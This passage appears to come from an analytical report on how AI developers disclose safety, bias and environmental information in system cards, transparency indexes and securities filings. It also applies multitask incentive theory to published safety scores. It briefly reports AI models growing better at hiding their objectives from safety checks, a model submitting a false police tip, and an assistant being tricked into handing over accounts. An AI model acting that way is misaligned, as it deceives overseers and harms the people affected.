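Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. These averages exaggerate the difference, because a developer gets a zero for every topic it skips at launch, while an outside study is scored only on the topics it tested. A paper on gender stereotypes, for example, is not marked down for leaving out electricity. Apart from leaderboards, the outside sources were also mostly peer-reviewed papers, and reviewers expect a full account of the method.

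The paper's tables allow a fairer comparison. The 186 releases were each scored on seven topics at launch, and 873 of the 1,302 scores (67%) were zeros. The other scores averaged about 1.7. Developers therefore explain their tests less fully than outsiders do, but more than half of the gap at launch comes from topics on which developers reported nothing.

The 0.77 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's industry average of 0.56. Companies made most of the 186 models, and weighting the paper's quarterly averages by the number of models gives 0.56 for all developers together. The 0.77 probably includes reports that developers published after launch, which supplied 13% of their scores and tended to be more detailed. Those reports would need to average about 2.2 to raise 0.56 to 0.77, which is plausible. The 0.56 is more relevant to a customer choosing a model on release day.

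| Developer | Releases | Bias | Environmental costs | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.0 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 0.0 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 0.0 | 0.32 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These scores are averages over several years and can differ from a company's current practice. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on bias, although by September 2026 Anthropic's card had a chapter on it and OpenAI's had no such heading. Mistral scores zero for environmental impact because the table counts only what a developer published at launch, and Mistral published its full life-cycle study of one of its models long after releasing that model. The rule makes some sense, because many customers have already chosen by the time a late report appears.

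Outsiders can test a model for bias even if its developer reports nothing, because anyone with access to the model can ask it questions. Measuring its energy use requires data from the developer or its data centers. The survey found 29 third-party evaluations of bias in Anthropic's models and none of their environmental impact.

### The decline in reporting

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting has declined, above all on environmental costs and bias. Combining their quarterly averages into longer periods, weighted by the number of models, gives this picture:

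| Released in | Models | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| January–June 2025 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 |

Environmental reporting clearly fell. The paper dates the drop to after the third quarter of 2023, but the average had already fallen from 1.43 in late 2022 to 0.5 in that quarter. Bias reporting declined less steeply, then rebounded in the third quarter of 2025 to above its 2022 level. That quarter included only 11 models, and four thorough reports would be enough to produce the whole score, so the rebound could easily reflect which companies happened to release models that summer. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-5 in August with BBQ results in its system card.

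The same problem affects the decline. The sample has more than four times as many models from 2024 as from 2022, and newcomers that report little pull the average down even if no established company changes its habits. Comparing each developer with its own past avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence of a decline than the averages do. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. The paper describes similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Meta had not stopped documenting its models altogether, since it earned 22 of a possible 24 points for environmental costs across its eight releases.

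### What developers said about their motives

Five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society group. All were anonymous, and the researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals.

Someone who designs AI models at a for-profit company said that evaluations often run only if they help get a product adopted, directly affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and, given the political climate, was "something we downplay". An employee of another company called the environment a touchy subject on which companies fear looking bad, "so they just don't report anything". A university researcher said that sensitive content gets more attention because companies already list offensive output as a reputational risk, whereas bias and unequal performance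 are less closely tied to reputation.

These statements describe withholding as this report defines it, and one of them comes from an employee talking about their own company. Such evidence is rare, but it doesn't show how common withholding is. The comment on the environment was about companies in general. The interviewers asked whether companies had run tests that they did not report, and why, but none of the published quotations describes a particular result that an employer withheld. The interviewers also showed people charts of the trends before asking them to explain the trends, which encourages people to offer an explanation even if they had no part in the decisions.

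Interviewees also gave more innocent reasons. Good tests don't exist for many of the topics, designing new ones takes a lot of time, and some teams lack the staff. Some computing providers won't reveal a data center's zip code, which a developer needs to work out the effects of its power use.

Commercial secrecy might explain why environmental reporting fell. A company that stops naming its chips and training time, to keep its methods from competitors, also loses the point that those details earned for environmental costs. An outsider couldn't tell whether the company was protecting its methods or was embarrassed by how much electricity it used. Difficulty can't explain the fall, because developers managed to report this information in 2022.

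If the model designer's account is typical, reporting a bias score to investors would give a company a reason to run the test, because the score would start to affect business metrics. But a bad score would also do more damage, so the company would have a stronger reason not to publish it. Only a legal requirement, the last of the designer's three conditions, would take away the choice of whether to publish.

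### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses how much energy a model's final training run used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

The score fell 18 points in one year, but the team had rewritten the index, so the two years are not directly comparable. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were revised and 55 were new. Some became stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

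The set of companies changed as well. The 2025 edition included xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14. Only seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, down from 14 the year before. For the other six companies it scored, the team searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. The drop in company reports matters because they had driven much of the 2024 improvement. Companies had used them to reveal information they had never published, on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

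Looking only at companies scored in both years removes the effect of the newcomers. Wan and colleagues list these falls:

| Company | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | No |
| Google | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | −37 | No |

All six companies faced the same new indicators. If Amazon and Google disclosed about as much as before, the new indicators lowered their scores by only two to six points, and most of Meta's loss must have another cause, unless the new indicators happened to cover subjects on which Meta was weak. Mistral's fall may be largely due to its missing report, although Anthropic also had no report and lost only five points. Separating these causes would require scoring the companies' 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators. Until that is done, the 18-point drop is poor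 evidence of how much disclosure declined across the industry. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the change in criteria before giving the two averages, but a reader who saw only the averages would miss it.

Some disclosures disappeared regardless of which indicators the index used. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it gave no figure, though it had one of the three highest scores in the index.

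The index also provides little information about bias. Earlier editions had an indicator for whether developers tested for unintentional harms, including bias. The new indicator covers risks in general, so a company could presumably earn the point with tests for hacking and biological weapons alone. A more useful indicator, which no company met adequately, is whether developers disclose how much their training data overlaps with their test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without behaving better.

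### Shared benchmarks and AI agents

In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI examined which developers publish results on well-known public tests for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Almost all the developers reported results on standard tests of mathematics, science and programming, but most results were missing for nine tests of safety, fairness and factual accuracy. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

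A developer with an empty cell may still have run safety tests, as Stanford HAI points out. Developers often use their own tests, which the table leaves out. The nine tests also become outdated, and a company that replaced an easy public test with a harder private one would lose a tick while learning more about its model. But outsiders could no longer check the result or compare it with a competitor's.

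Published results are rarely checked by a second party. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of a model and a test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Few of these results concern bias or safety specifically, so the rates may differ there, but the findings suggest that readers should be careful with any score from a single source.

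Published safety results are even scarcer for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four had their own system cards at the end of 2025: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 and no third-party testing for 23.

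Many of these agents run on models that have system cards, but you can learn little from a model's card about whether a particular agent stays within its permissions. Suppose a company builds a shopping assistant on Claude and lets it pay with a stored credit card. Whether it buys something the customer never approved depends partly on Claude and partly on the company's instructions, payment limits and confirmation steps, which Anthropic's tests don't cover. Browser agents, which can fill in forms and make purchases on their own, were missing the most safety information, at 64% compared with 43% for chat agents. Leon Staufer, who led the work, notes that developers are much more open about what their agents can do than about safety, and calls this a weaker form of "safety washing".

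### When an index becomes a target

The makers of these indexes want companies to respond to the scores. When the transparency index began in 2023, its co-creator Rishi Bommasani hoped the scores would motivate companies to improve, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. To some extent they did, and by 2024 companies had set up internal processes for the index and were publishing new information for it. Aiming for the score is harmless as long as companies can earn a point only by doing what it measures, such as disclosing their energy use.

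A developer can raise its score on the index without anyone learning how much energy its models used. Under the 2025 rules, a developer that trains its models on someone else's computers can earn the energy point by saying that it lacks the figure and naming the provider that has it. This rule is fair to small companies. Companies can also raise their scores by responding to the index team. After the team sent out its first scores in 2025, companies replied with corrections and new disclosures, and the average score rose by almost ten points. A higher score can therefore partly reflect having more staff to answer questions, though none of this shows that a company gamed the index.

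The team made the indicators stricter to stop companies from earning easy points, which is also why its 2024 and 2025 averages are so hard to compare. The same tradeoff would apply to any safety score in an annual report. Companies learn how to do well on a test that stays fixed, but investors can no longer follow the trend if it changes.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

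Of these surveys, this one comes closest to measuring safety, because one of its six areas includes models' results on outside safety tests. The rest of the evidence is mostly what companies publish or tell the institute, which cannot verify their claims and says it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. None of the 37 indicators covers energy use. Some give companies credit for cooperation or policy positions more than for safety, such as answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. They may be the more careful companies, but their answers also gave the graders more to credit.

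Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the transparency index in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see little to gain from a high one. IBM scored 95 on the same indicators, so these companies could probably have disclosed far more. If investors likewise punished the worst safety scores and ignored the best, publishing the scores would push the weakest companies to improve but give the others little reason to do more than keep up.

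## What securities filings tell investors about AI safety

A developer can leave bias or energy use out of a system card, but US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its material risks. Anthropic described its risks alongside its accounts in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion and its revenue from January to September 2026 at $33.2 billion. The 2025 accounts are audited, but the 2026 figures, which Anthropic completed in an amendment on November 2, are not.

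The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when they went public. The section makes up about 30% of Anthropic's filing, according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

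### Warnings without rates

The most quoted warning in Anthropic's S-1 is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic adds that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also tells investors that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

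None of these warnings includes a rate, although Anthropic has measured some, such as how often Fable 5.1 fails on harmful prompts (5.33% on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai). Investors can't infer these rates from the word "incomplete", which would also describe a failure rate of 50%.

Anthropic is much more exact about its customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 of them had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what they paid a year earlier, was about 900%. Investors can track these numbers from quarter to quarter, which they can't do with a warning.

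Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". (An aligned model pursues the goals its developer intended.) If a company reported that detected misbehavior had fallen by half, investors would not know whether the model had improved or had become better at avoiding detection.

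In the quoted passages, Anthropic acknowledges past events but gives few details. It says safeguards have been circumvented, but gives no date, method or number of cases. It also says "bad actors" have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, without saying whose AI or which attacks. ABC News gave a more concrete example from July 2026, in which Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation.

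In the November amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition of a threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Rijo lists this among the text added since October, so a prospectus can give investors new safety information, at least while the company is still revising it. After the listing, investors would normally have to wait for a quarterly report unless the company chose to file an 8-K.

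Despite the warnings in its prospectus, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It might have raised more without the warnings, but investors had been hearing most of these concerns from Anthropic for years, so they may have learned little new from the prospectus.

### Safety as a selling point and as a cost

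Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that its legal form is consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". It also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors.

Some critics see this as marketing. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors" while quietly weakening its safety pledges. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes nearly the opposite complaint after a close reading. He thinks Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

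Both could be right, because a company has reasons not to promise in its prospectus that it will put safety before profit. Investors could sue if the company broke that promise, and keeping it might drive some of them away.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how keeping to a limit can look like a cost. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The more reliably Claude keeps to that limit, the less useful it is to the Pentagon. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later labeled the company a supply-chain risk. By the time of the filing, a district court had largely sided with Anthropic and an appeals panel had upheld the label. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that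 the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers may delay or cancel purchases.

Anthropic's voting rules may weaken any pressure from shareholders over safety. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the trust picks four of the seven directors. Disappointed investors can therefore sell their shares but can't replace management. The share price still matters to shareholders, including the founders and much of the staff.

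### The missing token figures

Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a research project on AI disclosure, looked for operating figures in the filing and found no token volumes, no revenue or cost per token, and no figure for how much of Anthropic's contracted computing capacity is in use. They compare this with oil and gas, where the SEC requires producers to report how much they extract, their average sale price, and their average production cost per barrel.

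The third-quarter results show why an investor might want these figures. Anthropic's computing costs rose 77% from the previous quarter while its revenue rose 47%, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Higher prices and more customers would raise computing costs without making the models less efficient, but without token volumes, outsiders can't check how much of the rise came from each and how much came from models that need more computing per answer.

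Cost per token would need a common definition of a token, as Strauss and O'Reilly point out. Suppose two companies each spend one cent processing the same page, but the first company's software splits the page into 500 tokens and the second's splits it into 650. The second company would report a cost per token 23% lower, although it is no more efficient. Without a common definition, any company could improve its figure by splitting text more finely.

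If companies defined cost per token the same way, it would probably be easier to report beside financial results than a bias score, because an auditor could compare it with the computing costs in the accounts.

### The public benefit report

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also tell its shareholders how well it is serving its wider purpose, and it publishes a public benefit report. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complains that Anthropic's disclosures on this describe effort rather than results. In its system cards, for example, running 1,350 pairs of political prompts through a model is effort, and the model's 98.3% score for even-handedness is a result. Anthropic could therefore already give shareholders results on at least this subject.

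Chakravorti also objects that the prospectus treats harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. He reports that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of workers' skills.

Anthropic has no obvious reason to report some of his examples to its investors, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people before Claude existed and a Kenyan worker who labeled toxic content for OpenAI's ChatGPT. His point about overreliance is stronger, because Anthropic sells its models to businesses whose staff are supposed to check the output.

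### AI incidents in later filings

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, examined what companies tell investors after an AI incident, which a single prospectus can't show. They used the AI Incident Database, a public record drawn from media reports. They started with 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and could link 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months, using a method they had registered in advance.

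Companies identified the incident in four cases. In three more, they disclosed a directly related legal consequence without identifying the incident. They gave general warnings about AI in another 278 cases, but only 84 of those warnings matched both the technology and the harm. In the remaining 22 cases, the researchers found nothing related.

Slow reporting doesn't seem to explain the gap. Companies made three of the seven disclosures within six months and the other four within a year, and extending the search to two years found no more. Severity doesn't clearly explain it either. Companies disclosed two of the 42 most severe incidents and five of the other 265, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

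Financial effects and formal legal proceedings are a better guide to what companies disclosed. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million from its incident, and General Motors reported about $478 million from one at its driverless-taxi business, Cruise. But whether a loss is large depends on the company's revenue. A loss of $304 million would have equaled 6.6% of Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025, but only 1.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A fast-growing company could therefore report fewer incidents to investors without becoming any safer.

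*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applies a less demanding test, checking whether a company had warned of the type of harm that occurred. It sorts harms into 24 types, such as discrimination, privacy violations and security weaknesses. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three databases, and for 1,901 of these they had filings from an involved company both before and after the event. Two Claude models labeled the incidents and the filing passages, and their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 each.

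One of their examples shows that a general warning is enough to pass this test. In August 2018, Microsoft told investors that its AI datasets "may be insufficient or contain biased information". Three months later, a study of basketball players' photographs found that Microsoft's face-analysis software attributed more negative emotions to black players than to white players. The researchers count this incident as covered because Microsoft had warned of biased data. In its next quarterly report, Microsoft left the warning unchanged and gave investors no information about how biased the software was.

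Even by this standard, companies had disclosed the type of harm neither before nor after the event in 950 cases, exactly half. The two studies appear to disagree, since Chincholikar and Chawla found that almost no incidents reached investors, but most of the difference comes from what each counts as disclosure:

| What the company had to disclose | Study | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| At least a general warning about a related technology or harm | Chincholikar and Chawla | 92.8% |
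| The type of harm | Allmendinger and colleagues | 49.7% |
| At least a warning matching both the technology and the harm | Chincholikar and Chawla | 29.6% |
| The incident or a direct legal consequence | Chincholikar and Chawla | 2.3% |
| The incident itself | Allmendinger and colleagues | 1.7% |
| The incident itself | Chincholikar and Chawla | 1.3% |

The two studies give nearly the same estimate of how rarely companies report the incident itself. Their agreement is reassuring, although they share many incidents and both depend on what journalists chose to cover. Both also leave out private companies, which included Anthropic until November. OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, so securities filings don't cover a large part of the incident record.

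### Which harms companies warn about

Allmendinger and colleagues found large differences between kinds of harm, and large changes over time. This table gives the share of incidents for which the company had disclosed the type of harm by its next filing:

| Kind of harm | Earlier incidents | Incidents since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security weaknesses | 39% (2016–2019) | 81% |
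| Discriminatory or toxic output affecting groups or society | 15% (before 2024) | 97% |
| Damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 1% (before 2024) | 4% |

The rise from 15% to 97% is weak evidence of better reporting on bias, because it covers only 62 recent incidents and a sentence like Microsoft's is enough to count. Incidents also did little to drive the rise. In 82 cases, a discrimination incident hit a company that had not yet warned of discrimination, and the company added a warning by its next filing in only one of them.

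Companies seem to have added warnings about AI because other companies were doing so. The researchers found 972 cases of a company disclosing a type of AI harm for the first time. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and 27% came in the first three months of 2024 alone. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company.

The near-absence of warnings about damage to public information and democracy is harder to explain by fashion. A company that warns of many risks will match some incidents by chance, so the researchers estimated how often this would happen by shuffling the types of harm among each company's incidents a thousand times. By chance alone, 29% of incidents involving this kind of damage would have had a prior warning, but only 1% did.

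The findings suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. This explanation fits the pattern well, since a person whom a hiring tool rejects because of race can sue, while nobody in particular can sue over a decline in the quality of news. The researchers observed what companies disclosed and not what the incidents cost them, so they can't rule out that some companies faced a financial risk and didn't disclose it.

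If they are right, an investor document would cover bias better than harms spread across a whole society, and mainly where discrimination law is strong. A chatbot that gave worse answers in Swahili might never appear in one.

### Boilerplate

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports and found that many of the AI risk disclosures were boilerplate, or standard wording that would fit almost any company.

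The share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. In their 2025 filings, 380 of the 500 added or expanded such warnings, and at least 100 mentioned bias in AI inputs or outputs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings*. Some counts are even less informative about safety. Analysts for Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* counted any use of an AI-related term in an annual report as disclosure, which would include a company advertising its "machine learning".

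Allmendinger and colleagues tested how specific the warnings are by having two models compare 94 incidents with the passages that supposedly covered them. The main coder classified 46 passages as describing the harm for the same kind of system, 43 as describing it only in general terms or for another system, and 5 as not describing it at all. More than half of the 46 specific passages came from Tesla. Only 5 of the 27 Alphabet incidents had a specific passage.

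Companies also rarely tell investors more about a risk after an incident. For 845 incidents, the company had disclosed the type of harm both before and after. Companies left the warning unchanged after 378 of these, and after another 368 they reworded it without adding anything about the risk. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over other people's Instagram accounts, a serious failure to keep to authorized actions. Meta had already warned investors about security weaknesses in its AI, and it revised the wording afterwards without acknowledging the incident.

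Cybersecurity disclosures suggest that warnings become less informative when regulators ask for more of them without asking for facts. Studies had found that companies' warnings about cybersecurity were associated with later breaches. After the SEC published guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to include such warnings regardless of their exposure, and the association weakened.

A generic warning may still benefit the company. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which share prices fell less after AI incidents if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already taken the risk into account, which is the purpose of disclosure. But if a vague warning protects the share price as well as a detailed one, companies have little reason to provide the detail.

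### Why silence can be legal and vagueness safe

A company that leaves an incident out of its filings has not necessarily broken the law, because the incident may be immaterial to investors, especially at a company the size of Alphabet. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the SEC should define which AI incidents are material, but for now each company judges for itself.

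Even when SEC rules require a company to disclose a fact, investors often can't sue if the company leaves it out. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. The SEC can still enforce its own requirements. A prospectus carries more legal risk than an annual report because buyers can also sue if it omits a material fact that the rules require. This may partly explain Anthropic's 69,800 words.

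The law is stricter about half-truths, such as misleading investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred. The SEC charged Facebook and Altaba, formerly Yahoo, with doing this. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 over the misuse of user data, and Altaba paid $35 million over a data breach. An appeals court also let shareholders pursue a similar claim against Facebook, but other courts take a narrower view and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

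These cases help explain why Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" instead of presenting the problem as merely hypothetical. The law does not clearly require Anthropic to disclose how often this happens.

The SEC has also acted against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC charged Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI voice assistant for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the product eliminated the need for human order-taking, but most orders needed human help.

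Enforcement of this kind should discourage false safety claims, but it also makes exact figures riskier than vague ones. Suppose Anthropic stated in its annual report that Claude responds harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful prompts on its chat site, and a harder test later gave 97%. Shareholders who had lost money could argue that the first figure misled them, which they could not argue about a statement that safeguards are incomplete. The company might well win by showing that the tests differed, but it would still have to pay lawyers.

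Chakravorti points out that Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's own openness as a risk, because its statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". The evidence that other companies fear such lawsuits is less direct. The studies of filings measure wording, not motives, and lawyers would produce much the same boilerplate whether they were afraid of being sued or copying one another's text.

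Companies can be specific about harm even when they face legal risk. By February 2021, Tesla was telling investors that its vehicles "have been involved" in accidents causing death or injury and that it expected more. Overall, it had warned in advance of the type of harm in 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% at Alphabet and 41% at Meta. Fatal crashes are public, easy to count and likely to end in court, so Tesla had little to gain from being vague about them. Bias in a chatbot is usually none of these things unless someone outside the company tests for it.

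## What economic theory predicts when some goals are measured and others are not

Outsiders can count car crashes more easily than biased answers. If a company gains only from what outsiders can count, it has a reason to work on that and neglect the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem formally in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They start from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

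### The multitask model

A worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer cares about all of them but can measure only some, and pays the worker a fixed sum plus an amount for each unit of measured performance. The worker then chooses the division of effort that leaves them best off.

The main result follows from two assumptions. Workers do some work without a bonus because they don't dislike all of it, and an hour spent on one task makes an hour on another more of a burden. A bonus for the measured task therefore increases total effort but also draws effort away from the unmeasured task. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be.

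Home remodeling is one of the paper's examples. Delays are common and disruptive, yet homeowners' contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, whereas commercial construction contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality. Homeowners mostly can't, so a contractor paid for speed would skimp on care. If care is essential and the contractor can shift effort freely between speed and care, the best contract is flat pay, even though anyone can check a completion date.

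Investors don't write such contracts with AI companies, but a share price that responds to a safety score can act like a bonus.

### A worked example

A developer divides its safety effort between *m*, which raises a published score, and *u*, which does not. For instance, *m* could be training against a well-known set of jailbreaks, and *u* could be following up odd reports from users. The cost of the effort is

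½(m² + u²) + 0.5mu.

The last term makes the two kinds of work compete. The developer gains *w* for each unit of *m* and 0.6 for each unit of *u*, perhaps because its staff care about users or because it fears a scandal. It increases each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

m + 0.5u = w and u + 0.5m = 0.6.

Solving the two equations gives

m = (w − 0.3) ÷ 0.75 and u = (0.6 − 0.5w) ÷ 0.75.

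Suppose each unit of *u* adds 1 to true safety and each unit of *m* adds *v*. The table shows the effect of raising the reward for the published score when that score captures little of true safety (v = 0.3) and when it captures most of it (v = 0.8).

| Reward *w* | *m* | *u* | Cost | True safety, v = 0.3 | True safety, v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
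| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

When the reward rises from 0.6 to 1, the effort behind the published score and the cost of the developer's safety work both more than double. With the poor measure, however, true safety falls by a fifth. An investor who saw only the score and the safety budget would think the company had become much safer.

Raising *w* by 0.3 adds 0.4 to *m* and takes 0.2 from *u*, so each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort. A stronger reward therefore increases true safety only if *v* is above 0.5, the number that sets how strongly the two tasks compete in the cost formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, in general, a stronger reward helps only if the value of the measured task exceeds the value of the unmeasured one multiplied by the rate at which the first displaces the second.

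The condition applies only while the developer does both kinds of work. At w = 1.2 it has given up *u* entirely, so any further reward increases true safety again. But with v = 0.3, the reward would have to reach 1.73 to return true safety to its starting level, and the developer would be spending more than six times as much.

Nobody publishes *v*, and it surely differs between tests. The BBQ score probably has a low *v* for a landlord who uses a chatbot to choose tenants. OpenAI's replay of past programming tasks should have a higher *v* for the company's own programmers, because the tasks came from their work.

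Some safety work also makes other safety work easier. A team that builds software to replay old conversations, for example, can use it for both published tests and its own investigations. The last term in the formula would then be negative, and a reward for *m* would increase *u* as well. Publishing the same score could therefore help at one company and do harm at another, depending on how each organizes its work.

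Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest grouping easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with strong bonuses only for the first. An AI company could have a team that never works on published tests. The two kinds of work would then stop competing for the same people's time, but they would still compete for the same budget. Executives who care about the share price would still divide that budget.

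Rewards should also be weaker when a measure is noisy, because people who dislike risk have to be paid extra to accept a bonus that depends on luck. Anthropic's test of long conversations about self-harm has a margin of 14 points either way, so it would be a poor basis for a bonus even if it measured exactly the right behavior.

### Adding revenue

Revenue is a third goal, and companies measure it more precisely than safety. Suppose the developer can also put effort into revenue, and that each pair of tasks competes as strongly as *m* and *u* did above. If the reward is 0.6 per unit of effort for all three tasks, the developer puts 0.3 into each. If the reward for revenue then rises to 0.9, revenue effort rises to 0.75 and both kinds of safety effort fall by half, to 0.15, even though no one has tampered with a safety score.

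Now investors start to reward the published safety score, and *w* rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Measured safety effort increases by 0.3, of which a third comes at the expense of unmeasured safety work:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Measured safety effort | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Unmeasured safety effort | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Revenue effort | 0.75 | 0.65 |

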